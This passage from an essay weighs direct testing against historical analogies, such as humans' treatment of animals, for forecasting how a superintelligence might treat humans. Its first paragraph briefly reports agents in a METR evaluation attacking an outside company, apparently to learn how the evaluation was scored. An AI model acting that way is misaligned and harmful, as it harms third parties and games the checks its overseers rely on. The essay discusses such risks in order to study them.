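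Current tests rarely provide strong evidence about a superintelligence, because people can still switch off the systems they test. The tests are more useful for finding out what motives training produces. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents that attacked an outside company during an evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored. Few people would have predicted this motive from humans' reasons for harming animals, such as meat, land, money and sport.

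When direct evidence and analogy disagree about how AI systems behave today, the direct evidence should take priority. Analogy is more useful for questions that nobody can safely test, such as what happens after the weaker side has lost all means of resistance. Even there it is weak evidence, and tests of more capable systems should gradually replace some of it.

### Frequencies and mechanisms

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy warn that the past is an unreliable basis for dismissing the risks of AI. Their warning applies equally to anyone who forecasts human extinction from the fate of the mammoths. A past frequency can serve as a forecast only if the old cases resemble the new one in whatever affects the outcome, and nobody yet knows everything that would affect how a superintelligence treats humans.

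An analogy can be useful even if it doesn't show how often something happens. In 1940, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State twisted apart in a moderate wind, four months after it opened. Engineers learned how wind could set up a growing twist in a light, flexible deck, and they began testing new designs in wind tunnels, even though one collapse couldn't show them how often suspension bridges collapse. To apply the lesson, they needed to know whether the next bridge could twist in the same way, but not which class of bridges Tacoma Narrows belonged to.

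An exchange in Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's survey shows the same difference. Some sceptics compare worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The survey quotes the reply that building ever more capable AI is more like moving the human race to Mars without considering what people will breathe there. Neither comparison gives a probability, but the second suggests checking whether developers have a workable safety plan before they need one.

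Animal cases can also suggest what to check for in AI. The river snails died because people who wanted water didn't consider them, so researchers can test whether AI agents avoid harming bystanders their instructions never mention. The travel-agent experiment was roughly this kind of test, with animals as the bystanders. The pigeon dealers would have lost out by holding back while their rivals kept hunting. Regulators can watch for similar pressure among AI companies, which may take risks because they expect competitors to take them anyway.

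Checking the mechanism can also rule out a comparison, however many cases there are. People eat billions of chickens each year, but that is no evidence that an AI would farm humans for food, because an AI doesn't eat.
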